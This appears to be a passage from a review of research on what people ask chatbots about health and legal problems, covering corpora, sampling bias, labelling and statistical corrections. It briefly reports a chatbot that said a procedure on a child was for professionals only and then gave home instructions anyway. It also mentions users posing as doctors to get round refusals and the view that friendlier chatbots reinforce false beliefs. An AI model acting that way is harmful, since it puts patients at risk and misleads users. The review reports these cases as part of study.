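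Combined with the 23%, these figures suggest that about 6% of requests for treatment guidance named a treatment that both clinicians would reject, and about 11% named one that at least one would reject. That is still a lot of people, but far fewer than the quarter or third of patients who might appear to be asking chatbots to approve bad treatments.

Some of the inappropriate messages asked what dose to take of a herb or supplement that isn't an accepted treatment. In another, a parent wanted to do a procedure on a child at home. The chatbot answered that only professionals should do it, then gave instructions anyway. The clinicians' figures describe what users asked about and don't measure how often the chatbots complied.

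Users' false assumptions extend beyond treatments. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara and Mishra (2026) collected more than 1,100 health questions from Reddit in which a safe answer must first correct a mistaken assumption. They chose only questions with this problem, so the set is useful for testing whether models notice such mistakes, but not for estimating how often patients make them.

### Patients, students and people posing as doctors

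A corpus might contain a message like this invented one: "54-year-old man, chest pain for two hours, now in the left arm. What should be done first?" It could come from a medical student with an exam question, a nurse, someone testing the chatbot, or the man's wife.

HealthChat-11K is supposed to exclude students and professionals. In the human check, the annotator must reject anyone who is clearly asking for help with an assignment or research paper, or who is clearly a health professional, for example because they want a treatment protocol or a formal medical document. Most people don't reveal this much about themselves, and Paruchuri and colleagues admit that a question about the medical literature could come from a student, a researcher or a well-read patient.

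Some users also pretend to be clinicians so that the chatbot will answer more freely. A filter that excludes everyone who claims to be a clinician will remove the laypeople who tried hardest to get around a refusal.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes an attempt to separate professionals from laypeople in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of test conversations about health. The first filter used the dataset's tags and phrases such as "I am a doctor". A small language model then checked the conversations that the filter had assigned to laypeople and labelled another 828 as coming from professionals. The filter clearly missed many professionals' questions, even if the model was wrong about some of the 828. Neither step would catch a patient who types "I am a doctor".

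Test questions are a particular concern in HealthChat-11K because so much of it comes from a site built for comparing models. In one of the paper's examples, a user reports dizziness, a runny nose, trouble breathing, boredom and no appetite, and asks what is wrong. The user may be a sick teenager or someone typing for fun. Gemini's instructions excluded tests of the chatbot's abilities and obvious role-play, but a realistic test question looks the same as a real one.

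If researchers kept only conversations with convincing personal detail and several follow-up questions, they would lose many of the short conversations that make up more than half of the set, including those of real patients who asked one question and got what they needed.

Messages that may not come from real patients are a much bigger problem for claims about what patients ask than for replays, in which old messages are sent to a newer model. The model should answer a question about chest pain safely whoever sent it.

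Repeat users are another problem. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that power users dominate WildChat. One person with a long illness or an obsession with fasting could supply dozens of health conversations. Most of HealthChat-11K comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has no hashed IP addresses, so nobody can check which of those conversations came from the same person.

Anyone who repeats the study on WildChat-4.8M will also have to account for its bot traffic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* started with 1,016,665 English conversations from the newer part of that corpus, and only 247,830 remained after a filter for frequently repeated phrases.

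### Mental health and countries outside the West

Some researchers now ask people to donate their ChatGPT histories. Donors can also answer a questionnaire, which reduces the uncertainty about who is asking. They know about the research when they donate, but they used ChatGPT for their own purposes, mostly before they had heard of the study.

For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), Sehgal, Folk and colleagues recruited 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who donated 187,093 conversations. GPT-4o-mini labelled 16,618 of them as health (8.9%) and another 6,639 as mental health (3.5%), but the researchers did not validate these labels and describe them as exploratory. Both shares are far above the 0.9% of WildChat's English conversations that were included in HealthChat-11K. OpenAI says more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about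 health care, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

The participants also completed a standard questionnaire about depression. Among the 195 whose scores indicated at least moderate symptoms, mental health made up a modestly larger share of conversations on average (5.7%, compared with 3.1% for the others). These participants also used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m.

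Sehgal and colleagues then tried to predict from language alone which participants had the higher scores. Their best model was only slightly better than guessing. Of the people it flagged, 34% had such scores, compared with 25% of all participants. The model used each person's whole message history. A researcher using WildChat usually has only one or two conversations per address, and so has little hope of identifying which users are depressed.

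HealthChat-11K can't show what people ask in other languages, and its LMSYS conversations aren't labelled by country. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) provide a comparison in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their chat histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. They used software to group these by topic and found 15,555 about health. They then used GPT-4o-mini to sort the health conversations by intent, using categories developed for Microsoft's chatbot in *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes and colleagues, 2026).

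| Country | Health conversations | Share of all conversations | General information, as a share of health | Emotional wellbeing, as a share of health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6,343 | 7.1% | 31.0% | 8.9% |
| Nigeria | 2,976 | 6.7% | 48.9% | 1.8% |
| Brazil | 4,657 | 11.6% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Pakistan | 1,579 | 5.4% | 31.2% | 9.8% |

General information was the most common category everywhere, consistent with HealthChat-11K. Questions about symptoms and about managing a condition together made up roughly another third. But emotional wellbeing was almost ten times as common in Brazil as in Nigeria, so the high rank of mental health in HealthChat-11K may not hold elsewhere.

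Some messages in the general information category are probably about personal problems. To check the labels, one author classified 100 messages without seeing GPT-4o-mini's labels. The two agreed on 82% of the messages, for a kappa of 0.78. When they differed, GPT-4o-mini had often labeled a message as general information where the author saw something more specific.

Between 46% and 64% of the health conversations, depending on the country, were about the user's own health. In three of the four countries, women asked about a dependent far more often than men did. In Nigeria, these questions made up 11% of women's health conversations and 1% of men's. India was the exception, at 3% for both.

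## What do people ask chatbots about law?

People who raise a legal matter with a chatbot most often want to know what they can or should do in their own situation. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) examined 2,122 English WildChat conversations and found legal content in 1,367. In 712 of those (52.1%), the main request was for advice about the user's own rights and options.

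A Czech legal-advice service and a British charity have also collected people's legal questions. More is known about how they recruited their users, but their figures look quite different.

### Legal content and guidance seeking

A conversation has legal content if it discusses such things as laws, courts, contracts or official procedures. It counts as guidance seeking only if the user also wants personal or practical help. These invented pairs show the difference:

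| Subject | Legal content only | Guidance seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction | Translate this eviction notice into Spanish. | This notice gives me 14 days to leave. Can my landlord do that? |
| Inheritance | Write a scene in which two brothers fight over a will. | My father left everything to my brother. Can I contest the will? |
| Employment | Which of these four cases is an unfair dismissal? | My boss halved my hours after I complained. What should I do? |
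| Asylum | Should governments let asylum seekers work sooner? | I applied for asylum in May. When may I start work? |

The middle column follows the labelling instructions in Mohseni's bachelor's thesis, *Uncertainty-Aware Legal Query Routing with Small Language Models*. These instructions are for an earlier version of the dataset and exclude translation, fiction, exam questions and policy debate.

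The rule sorts conversations by what the user typed, which can differ from what the user needs. Someone who wants an eviction notice translated may well have just received one, and may need help more than most. But the thesis's instructions include any question about whether something is legal, even if the person asking has nothing at stake. The page for the guidance-only version of that earlier dataset, *WildChat Legal Classification V2 LegalOnly*, includes a question about whether Tor, software for browsing anonymously, is legal in China.

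### An odd number in the sample

According to the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra screened WildChat for legal content. The researchers kept the 1,061 conversations it classified as legal and added 1,061 chosen at random from those it classified as non-legal. A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then labelled all 2,122 conversations from scratch, reading only the users' messages.

Sol found legal content in 1,367 conversations. Even if Sol agreed with Terra on every conversation in the legal half, at least 306 must have come from the half that Terra had rejected, which is 29% of that half. If the rejected half were a random sample of all the English conversations in WildChat that Terra labeled as having no legal content, Terra would have missed legal content in well over 100,000 conversations and found it in only about a thousand. This is very hard to believe of a corpus with so much code and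 fiction.

Mohseni's thesis offers a likely explanation. Its dataset also has 2,122 conversations in two halves of 1,061, but the split is between conversations where users sought guidance and those where they didn't. GPT-5.4 first sorted conversations into legal, non-legal and maybe legal, then looked more closely at the legal and maybe-legal ones. The thesis counts 7,256 conversations at this stage, before balancing. Mohseni kept all 1,061 where users sought guidance and drew the other half at random from the rest. In many of those, users would naturally discuss law without asking for help, so the 306 may not be reversals.

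The paper itself also contains some evidence for this explanation. Mohseni and Spanakis used the conversations' "initial guidance labels" to choose 200 for human review, and a screen for legal content alone would not have produced those labels. But the explanation is unconfirmed, because they name a different screening model and don't say that they reused the thesis's sample.

According to the dataset page, GPT-5.4's first pass left about 11,000 candidates. The page, the thesis and the paper all omit how many conversations were screened.

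The explanation affects how to read one of the paper's main results, that 972 of the 1,367 legal conversations (71.1%) seek guidance. If the thesis describes the same sample, that sample includes every guidance conversation GPT-5.4 found but only about one in six of the other candidates, so 71.1% is too high for WildChat as a whole. Mohseni and Spanakis do call the sample enriched and warn against reading its percentages as prevalence.

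### Who checked the labels

Two reviewers with backgrounds in computer science went through the 200 conversations. They agreed on 96.5% of the guidance labels before discussing their differences (kappa 0.93). Their final count of guidance-seeking conversations was 84, compared with Sol's 88.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both reviewers saw Sol's label and decided whether to correct it. Two people who accepted every label would have agreed perfectly. No lawyer independently checked the topics. The reviewers checked only whether a conversation sought guidance and what its main topic was, so the figures for types of request, secondary topics and the point at which a user first asks for help come from Sol's labels alone.

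### What WildChat's users wanted

Sol gave each conversation with legal content one main type of request:

| Main request | Example | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights and options | Whether a landlord can evict the user | 712 | 52.1% |
| Information or explanation | How civil and criminal law differ | 293 | 21.4% |
| Procedure | How to file an appeal | 180 | 13.2% |
| Drafting | Writing a termination clause | 137 | 10.0% |
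| Other | Making a quiz about contract law | 26 | 1.9% |
| Document review | What a clause means | 19 | 1.4% |

A conversation could also have secondary types. For example, someone who wants to know whether to contest a will may first need to know what an executor is. Including secondary types, 62.5% of the conversations contain a request about rights and options, and 36.6% contain a request for information.

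The request types don't exactly match the guidance label. Requests about rights, procedure, drafting and document review add up to 1,048, but Sol found only 972 conversations that seek guidance, so at least 76 requests that sound practical didn't count as seeking guidance. Some may have been for contracts written for a class, but the paper doesn't discuss them.

Among the 972 guidance conversations, immigration and citizenship was the most common main topic (14.1%), followed by criminal law (11.4%), intellectual property (11.3%), business (11.0%) and tax (10.8%). Employment accounted for 9.0%, housing for 8.3%, consumer and personal finance for 5.6%, and family and estates for 5.2%.

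Immigration ranks first partly because of how the researchers defined the topics. The thesis also used 14 topics, but none for tax or inheritance. Its largest topic was "other", with 168 of 1,061 conversations, ahead of business with 157 and immigration with 137. In the paper, "other" has only five conversations. Combining tax with business in the paper's list would again move immigration out of first place.

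About a quarter of the guidance conversations (25.3%) span several topics. One user on the dataset page is an international student in Canada who already works 20 hours a week and wants to sell food on the side. The answer depends on the student's visa and on the rules for small businesses, and a chatbot that considered only one could get the student into trouble. Business law is the main topic in 11.0% of the guidance conversations but comes up in 17.9%. Government and administrative law is the main topic in 7.5% and comes up in 15.2%.

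The users on the dataset page include an employer in Dubai, a person who wants to dismiss an employee for a bad attitude, and somebody planning a global online casino with as little liability as possible, so not all of them are tenants and workers who can't afford a lawyer. Another user wanted a cease-and-desist letter for a friend, and what looks like the friend's full name is still in the text.

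### When the legal question comes late

In 305 of the 972 guidance conversations (31.4%), the user asked for guidance only after the first message. One conversation on the dataset page opens with a greeting and a question about the first McDonald's, and the user does not raise the citizenship of a son born in the United States until the twelfth message.

A conversation with one user message can't change course, so the share that started with something else must be higher among longer conversations. Of the 200 conversations the reviewers read, 96 have a single user message. If the guidance conversations are similar, about 60% of the longer ones started with something else. A researcher who classified conversations by their opening message would miss many of these. However, nobody checked Sol's labels for where the request begins.

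The messages are also long, with a median of 51 words, well above the average in HealthChat-11K. Pasted letters and contracts may explain some of the difference, as may the many LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations in HealthChat-11K.

Mohseni and Spanakis also trained small classifiers to find guidance requests. A simple one that relies on words and letter sequences correctly classified 168 of the 200 reviewed conversations, and ModernBERT-large, a small language model, correctly classified 169. ModernBERT-large found 79 of the 84 guidance requests but wrongly flagged 26 of the other 116 conversations. It named the correct topic for 64 of the 84 requests, compared with 57 for the simple classifier. None of the differences between the classifiers was statistically significant. Either one could pick out likely guidance requests in a newer corpus, but a person would still have to check them.

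### A Czech legal-advice service

Kuk and Harasta (2025), in *LLMs & Legal Aid*, studied questions that people had knowingly submitted to a legal service. Frank Bold, a Czech group that includes a law firm and a nonprofit advice centre, let the public ask GPT-4 legal questions from May to July 2023. It publicized the experiment through its mailing lists, and several prominent news sites covered it. Users had to register with their full name and an email address. Removing duplicates and irrelevant queries left 3,847 queries from 1,252 users.

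Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the service didn't allow follow-up questions. A user typed a question into a box, waited up to three minutes and got one answer. Software searched Frank Bold's own guides and articles, and later some legislation, for relevant passages to give to GPT-4. The site listed the areas of law in which the tool worked best and warned that it couldn't draft documents.

Kuk and Harasta read 200 random queries to develop three yes-or-no categories, then had GPT-4o apply them to the whole set:

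- 30% of the queries gave facts about the user's case.
- 35% asked for advice on what to do, and the other 65% asked for information about the law.
- 29% set requirements for the answer, such as a particular structure.

Many of the information requests were about a legal concept, such as an easement, or about which statute or authority was relevant. People who wanted advice often asked which procedure to choose, what it would cost, or how likely they were to win. Kuk and Harasta consider it unrealistic to expect a chatbot to answer many of these questions, because an answer requires first-hand knowledge of how particular courts work.

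Half of the queries had 117 characters or fewer, and a few were a single word, such as "divorce". But some users who described their case included far too much information. Kuk removed personal details before Harasta saw the data, and found the amount of them "staggering". Kuk and Harasta guess that users don't know which facts are relevant and are afraid of leaving out an important one. A lawyer could have asked for just the relevant facts.

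The way the three categories combine is strange. In Kuk and Harasta's scheme, people who treat GPT-4 like a human expert give facts, ask for advice and leave the form of the answer open. Only 129 queries did all three. People who treat it like a search engine do the opposite on every count, and only 117 queries fit that description. If the three labels had nothing to do with one another, the overall shares would produce far more of both:

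3,847 × 0.300 × 0.351 × 0.714 ≈ 289

3,847 × 0.700 × 0.649 × 0.286 ≈ 500

Perhaps people who described their case also tended to specify what kind of answer they wanted. GPT-4o may also have mistaken precise questions for instructions about the answer. Kuk and Harasta did not check any of GPT-4o's labels, and they warn that another method could give significantly different shares.

### Conversations from people in a dispute

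JUSTICE, a British legal charity, worked with the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, to find people who had already used a chatbot for a legal problem. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. They took part through Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity.

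Of these participants, 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help, information or advice about it. Legal problems were about equally common at all ages, but 26% of people aged 18 to 24 with a recent problem had used a chatbot for it, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Chatbot users were also more often male and employed.

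The researchers asked the 233 people to share their conversations as anonymized screenshots or text, and 77 did. Consumer disputes were common, including faulty goods, late repairs and refused refunds. So were housing problems such as deposits, evictions and difficult neighbours. Others asked about dismissal, discrimination, divorce, debt collection, insurance or medical negligence. Legal aid does not cover most of these problems.

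People most commonly used chatbots to ask direct questions about rights and procedures. One person asked what would happen in court and how to address the magistrates, according to the Law Gazette. Another asked the chatbot to put an email from their own lawyer into "normal person language".

Some people used the chatbot to check their lawyers' conduct. Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* describes a woman who thought it unprofessional that her solicitor had used Google Maps to verify a building's height. Another client asked whether a conveyancer should have requested their mortgage funds without their consent.

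Drafting was among the most frequent uses. People asked chatbots to make complaints they had written more forceful or less confrontational. Others wanted a letter written from scratch. One person asked for a script to read over the phone after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a home they had left months earlier.

Many also wanted reassurance. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) quotes one person who feared being sacked and felt "a little lost and powerless". Another was scared of going to court. JUSTICE worries that people who seek comfort and legal help in the same conversation may get worse advice, because there is evidence that friendlier chatbots are more likely to reinforce false beliefs.

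These conversations include uses that the WildChat study could easily miss. Its taxonomy has no category for comfort or for checking a lawyer's work, so Sol would probably have classified a frightened tenant's messages under rights and options. But JUSTICE gives no percentages for the kinds of help in the 77 conversations. Two-thirds of the chatbot users shared no conversations, and they may well have had the most private or embarrassing problems.

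In the same survey, only 6% of the people who used a chatbot for their dispute relied on it alone. Chatbot users turned to 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, although the chatbot itself may account for part of that gap. They were less likely than the others to have sought a solicitor's advice (about 34% compared with 45%), but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice, a charity, or a legal helpline.

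JUSTICE's findings do not show that chatbots replace solicitors, because it reports no adjustment for age or type of problem. Younger people may have different disputes, such as a withheld deposit rather than a contested inheritance.

### Why the shares differ

The three studies counted different things:

| | Mohseni and Spanakis | Kuk and Harasta | JUSTICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Anonymous users of a free general chatbot | Registered users of a Czech legal service | UK survey participants with a recent dispute |
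| Unit | Whole conversation | Single query | Person |
| Main share | 71.1% of legal conversations seek guidance | 35.1% of queries seek advice | 16.3% of people with a dispute used a chatbot |

The share of legal questions that seek advice can depend heavily on whether a study counts conversations or individual queries. Suppose someone asks what an easement is, then which office registers one, and finally whether to sue the neighbour who has blocked theirs. The WildChat study would count this as one conversation that seeks guidance, so the share would be 100%. Frank Bold would count three queries, and only the last clearly asks for advice, so the share would be 33%.

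The two studies also define their categories differently. The Czech study classifies the question about where to register an easement as a request for information, but the WildChat study could count it as guidance because it asks for a practical step. Frank Bold's 35% is therefore closer to a measure of advice in the narrow sense, and the two studies provide no evidence that Czech users were half as likely to want help with their own problems.

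Recruitment affected which topics people asked about. Frank Bold's advice centre specializes in public-interest matters such as environmental law, corruption and local government, and told users so. JUSTICE recruited people who had a dispute, which excludes anyone planning a company or wondering whether they may post a remix online. This probably largely explains why intellectual property and business rank so high in WildChat but don't appear in JUSTICE's list of common problems.

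What people asked for also depended on what each service allowed. Drafting makes up 10.0% of the WildChat requests and was very common in the British conversations, but Frank Bold had told its users not to expect drafting. Its users also had only one chance per query to mention relevant facts, and 70% of the queries contained none. The WildChat annotations record whether users gave personal context, but the paper doesn't report how often they did, so the two can't be compared.

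The legal system must also matter. In Britain, the limits of legal aid leave many people to handle housing and employment problems on their own. WildChat's English-speaking users come from all over the world, and many of them ask about moving to another country. It is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the law itself, because no two of these studies covered comparable people using the same chatbot.

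### Do users say which country's law applies?

None of the three studies measured how often users state their jurisdiction. Frank Bold's users could reasonably assume that a Czech service would apply Czech law. According to the WildChat dataset page, a user's mention of a place stays in the text, but the labels have no separate field for it.

That page previews 30 guidance conversations, and in about 14 of them the preview identifies a country, a state or a legal system. The preview is too small and too heavily abridged for a reliable estimate, but the pattern makes sense. People who ask about a visa almost have to name a country, while the users who asked about dismissing an employee and about a dead person's bank account did not name one.

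Even users who name a country may not be specific enough. One participant in the JUSTICE study told the chatbot to act as a senior UK family solicitor, but family law in Scotland differs from that in England and Wales.

People also leave out other important facts. *LexPilot* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 Chinese undergraduates read about a real civil case for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. Law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered key, while other students included 68.1% in messages of similar length. Real plaintiffs know their own cases much better, but they may be just as unsure which details matter.

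When a user leaves out relevant facts, a chatbot could ask for them, but legal experts in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) complained that chatbots often failed to do so. A chatbot that doesn't ask may assume which country's rules apply. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese on subjects such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts.

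Without that instruction, replies in English often stayed general or compared several countries. Wang and Suresh deliberately wrote vague prompts, so their results don't show how often real users get the wrong country's law. The risk is greatest for someone like an immigrant in Germany who asks about unemployment benefits in English or Chinese and forgets to mention Germany.

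## How far do percentages from these corpora hold for the wider public?

Percentages from public chat corpora are poor estimates of what the wider public asks chatbots. The error may be modest for a broad topic such as health, but it could be large for a narrow one such as sexual health or eviction, and researchers can't measure it from the corpus alone.

The Allen Institute for AI, which released WildChat, warns that the dataset's users may not represent the broader population. However, The Washington Post analyzed WildChat in 2024 and reported that researchers consider the conversations "largely representative of how people use chatbots", according to beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*.

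The population of chatbot users also keeps changing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that early users were disproportionately male, that the gap has since narrowed greatly, and that use has grown faster in lower-income countries. A sample from 2023 would therefore be out of date even if it had represented users perfectly at the time.

### Who arrives

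WildChat's chatbots ran on Hugging Face, so Zhao and colleagues expect that most users had some connection to the IT industry. People also posted the address on Reddit forums, which may have brought in many of their members.

The United States accounts for 21.6% of the users' IP addresses, Russia for 15.6%, China for 10.0% and Hong Kong for 4.6%. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, China or Hong Kong, so many people there may have come because they had no easy alternative. Americans could have used ChatGPT itself, and those who chose an obscure free copy are probably unusual in other ways. A percentage for the whole corpus averages over these groups in proportions that don't match any real population.

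The LMSYS site also served many countries, but Zheng and colleagues describe most of its users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. They grouped messages from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics, five of which concerned coding and software. Two others contained many near-identical messages that probably came from scripts. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both corpora, reports two more unusual clusters, one of requests for Midjourney image prompts in WildChat and one about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

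Knowing who used a chatbot doesn't tell us which topics are overrepresented in its corpus. When Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, only 6.7% were about coding, although one would expect IT workers to ask mainly about code. Creative writing and other writing help made up 61.9%.

### What people choose to type

WildChat's anonymity and its notice about publication may have influenced users in opposite ways. People who don't need an account may ask about things they would be ashamed to have on record, such as a sexually transmitted infection. But someone who has just agreed to publication may leave out the name of their clinic or ask the question somewhere else.

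The evidence for the first effect is fairly good. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT. Most of the flagged turns in WildChat were sexual. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that people also used WildChat because they could seek forbidden content there without risking a ban from OpenAI.

Researchers call the second effect an observer effect because it comes from knowing that someone is watching. Yan and colleagues consider it a weakness of corpora such as WildChat, as do Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), who collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 volunteers for *Bowling with ChatGPT*. Neither team measured it. WildChat contains so much pornography that the notice is unlikely to have made users behave respectably, but people can be uninhibited about fiction and still guarded about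 their own illness.

Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 51% of the health conversations in their volunteers' histories, nearly all of which predate the study. A much lower figure for WildChat, using the same labels, would be evidence that its users held back personal information. But they compared the two datasets only on size, length and activity. Their volunteers averaged 6.0 turns per conversation, while similarly active WildChat users averaged 2.6. In shorter conversations, users have less opportunity to mention personal history or to raise a legal question that would only come up at the twelfth message.

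### What people share and what archives keep

A shared-link corpus contains only conversations that somebody chose to share. People may post an absurd answer about haemorrhoids on Reddit, but they have little reason to create a link to a dull, correct one. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that explanations, information retrieval and code were much more common in ShareGPT than in WildChat, and they attribute this to users' choices about what to share.

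A web archive then has to save the page. This step affects the mix of chatbots in a corpus, and Yan and colleagues found that people use chatbots for different purposes, for example Perplexity for finding information and Claude for technical work. Grok supplied about 10% of the conversations in ShareChat but 33% of those in *sharetrawl*. The share of health questions could therefore differ between the two corpora even if each chatbot's users asked the same things in both.

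The Washington Post's later study has the same weakness. beSpacific's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for* describes its material as conversations that users had shared and the Internet Archive had preserved.

### What the filters take out

The standard release of WildChat-4.8M leaves out toxic conversations, about 33% of the total, but keeps those with personal details. LMSYS-Chat-1M leaves out conversations with personal details but keeps toxic ones.

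WildChat-4.8M is worse than LMSYS-Chat-1M for studying sexual health or self-harm because its public version leaves out conversations that moderation tools flagged. A tool that looks for sexual content may well flag a question such as "Is it normal to bleed after sex?" LMSYS-Chat-1M still includes the 863 conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged for self-harm, and probably others that the tool missed.

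The LMSYS filter removes more of the detailed legal cases than WildChat's does. If a tenant pasted in an eviction notice with a name and address at the top, WildChat would mask the name and address, while LMSYS would try to drop the whole conversation. The people who gave a chatbot the most facts about their case are therefore the most likely to be missing from LMSYS.

A toxicity filter is also more likely to remove long conversations. Zheng and colleagues label a whole conversation unsafe if any message in it is flagged. If a tool wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently of one another, a filter with this rule would remove 2% of harmless conversations with two messages and 33% of those with 40, such as an hour-long conversation with a chatbot about depression.

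Researchers then add their own filters. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excludes explicit and adversarial conversations, and those in which the chatbot refused immediately. Most of these refusals followed invalid input, but a study of medical advice that used the same rule would also exclude refusals to discuss a dose. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) excludes conversations with only one user message, which make up 55% of HealthChat-11K. These filters suit the two studies, but the remaining samples can't show how common medical questions are.

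### How selection changes a percentage

A simple formula describes the combined effect of all these steps. It uses odds, the number of health conversations divided by the number of others:

observed odds = true odds × (chance that a health conversation is included ÷ chance that another conversation is included)

Suppose that 5% of all chatbot conversations are about health, but only 1% of those in a corpus are:

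true odds: 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.0526

observed odds: 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.0101

ratio of chances: 0.0101 / 0.0526 ≈ 0.19

Suppose 50,000 of a million conversations are about health, and a corpus includes 1% of the rest, or 9,500 conversations. If it also includes 96 health conversations, they make up 1% of the corpus, although health accounts for 5% of the million. A health conversation would then be about one-fifth as likely to be included as any other.

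No step has to be very selective to produce such a gap, because the ratios multiply. If health conversations pass each of three steps at 58% of the rate for other conversations, they pass all three at about 20% of the rate for others (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.20).

A filter can also make a topic look more common than it is. The toxicity filter in WildChat-4.8M kept about 67% of all conversations. Suppose it kept 95% of ordinary health questions but only 30% of those about sexual health (both rates are invented). Filtering would then multiply the share of ordinary health questions by about 1.4 (95/67), so a true share of 3% would appear as 4.2%. It would multiply the share of sexual health questions by about 0.45 (30/67), so a true share of 1% would appear as less than 0.5%.

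The formula can't correct a percentage on its own, because the ratio has to come from outside the corpus, but it can show how much a conclusion depends on that ratio. If health conversations could be anywhere from a third to three times as likely as other conversations to be included, an observed 5% is compatible with a true share between 1.7% and 13.6%.

Comparisons within a corpus can be more reliable than the percentages themselves. A corpus may capture health questions at a different rate from other questions, but if the ratio between those rates stays the same from one year to the next, a doubling in the odds of a health question reflects a real change in the wider public's use. In WildChat the ratio may well have changed, since GPT-4 was unavailable for four months of 2023 and bots arrived in large numbers after September 2024.

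### A direct test against Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson tested how typical WildChat is by comparing it with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. GPT-4o-mini assigned each conversation to one of 30 subjects. Among people who used the chatbots on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat use and 5.1% of Copilot use, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%.

Health and law look much closer:

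| | Copilot | WildChat | Copilot, without programming and creative writing | WildChat, without programming and creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 4.7% | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| Law and politics | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.7% | 5.5% |

The last two columns, calculated from the first two, suggest that WildChat's health share is low because it contains so many stories and so much code. Among the remaining conversations, health is about as common as in Copilot.

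The match for law and politics in the first two columns is probably a coincidence, since it disappears in the last two. The category also mixes legal problems such as evictions with political topics such as elections, and Zhao and colleagues noticed many political questions in WildChat. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the comparison about how well WildChat represents legal problems.

Across all 30 subjects, WildChat resembled Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones. Hicke and Tomlinson measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases the more they differ. The divergence between WildChat and Copilot was 0.19 for the most active users and 0.28 for occasional ones. They conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use.

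Copilot's users don't represent the general public either. The sample covers only the English-language interface, and many people used Copilot like a search engine, to look up a fact or find a website. Some of the difference between the two samples may therefore be specific to Copilot.

The Post's claim still seems too strong. In *What do people really ask chatbots?*, Willison gives the Post's results for a random sample of 458 WildChat queries, of which 21% were creative writing and roleplay and 7% were coding. The usual margin of error for the 21% is about 4 percentage points, but that covers only chance variation in which WildChat queries were sampled, not any difference between WildChat and the public. WildChat does show a wide range of real uses, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* seems about right in calling it probably the best public dataset but not a representative one.

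### When most flagged conversations are false alarms

Even a representative corpus would give wrong percentages if the labels were poor, and the problem is worst for rare topics. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 conversations are about health. A model finds 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 98% of the others (its specificity):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About health | 95 | 5 | 100 |
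| Not about health | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flagged conversations (32%) are about health. The model's estimate of 2.9% is almost three times the true share.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect diagnostic tests. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

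(0.0293 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0093 / 0.93 = 0.01

The correction works only if the error rates are accurate. If the specificity is 97.5% instead of 98%, the corrected percentage falls to about 0.5%. At 98.5% it rises to 1.5%, and at 97% it is negative. To measure a specificity near 98% to within half a point, researchers would have to check about 3,000 conversations that are not about health. The human checks in the health and law studies covered a few hundred conversations at most, and many covered only conversations the model had flagged.

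Correcting for precision removes conversations wrongly labelled as healthcare but doesn't add back those that were missed. Mireshghallah and colleagues' figure of 4.1% for healthcare falls to about 3.6% if their average precision of 87% applies to that category. If GPT-4 also missed three in ten healthcare conversations, the true share would be about 5.1%.

### Putting an enriched sample back in proportion

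Researchers often build an enriched sample, which over-represents a rare kind of conversation, because a random sample would contain too few cases to study. They can still estimate shares for the whole corpus if they know how they drew each part. They calculate the result for each part, then weight it by that part's share of the corpus.

Hicke and Tomlinson weighted their sample to match the corpus when they checked whether GPT-4o-mini could identify if a chatbot had completed the user's task. They drew equal numbers of conversations that the model had labelled completed, partially completed and not completed. One of the two human annotators agreed with 77% of the "completed" labels, 23% of the "partially completed" ones and 59% of the "not completed" ones, or 52% overall. But "completed" is by far the most common label in WildChat, so weighting raised that annotator's estimated agreement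 to 72% for the whole corpus. The other annotator's rose from 39% to 81%.

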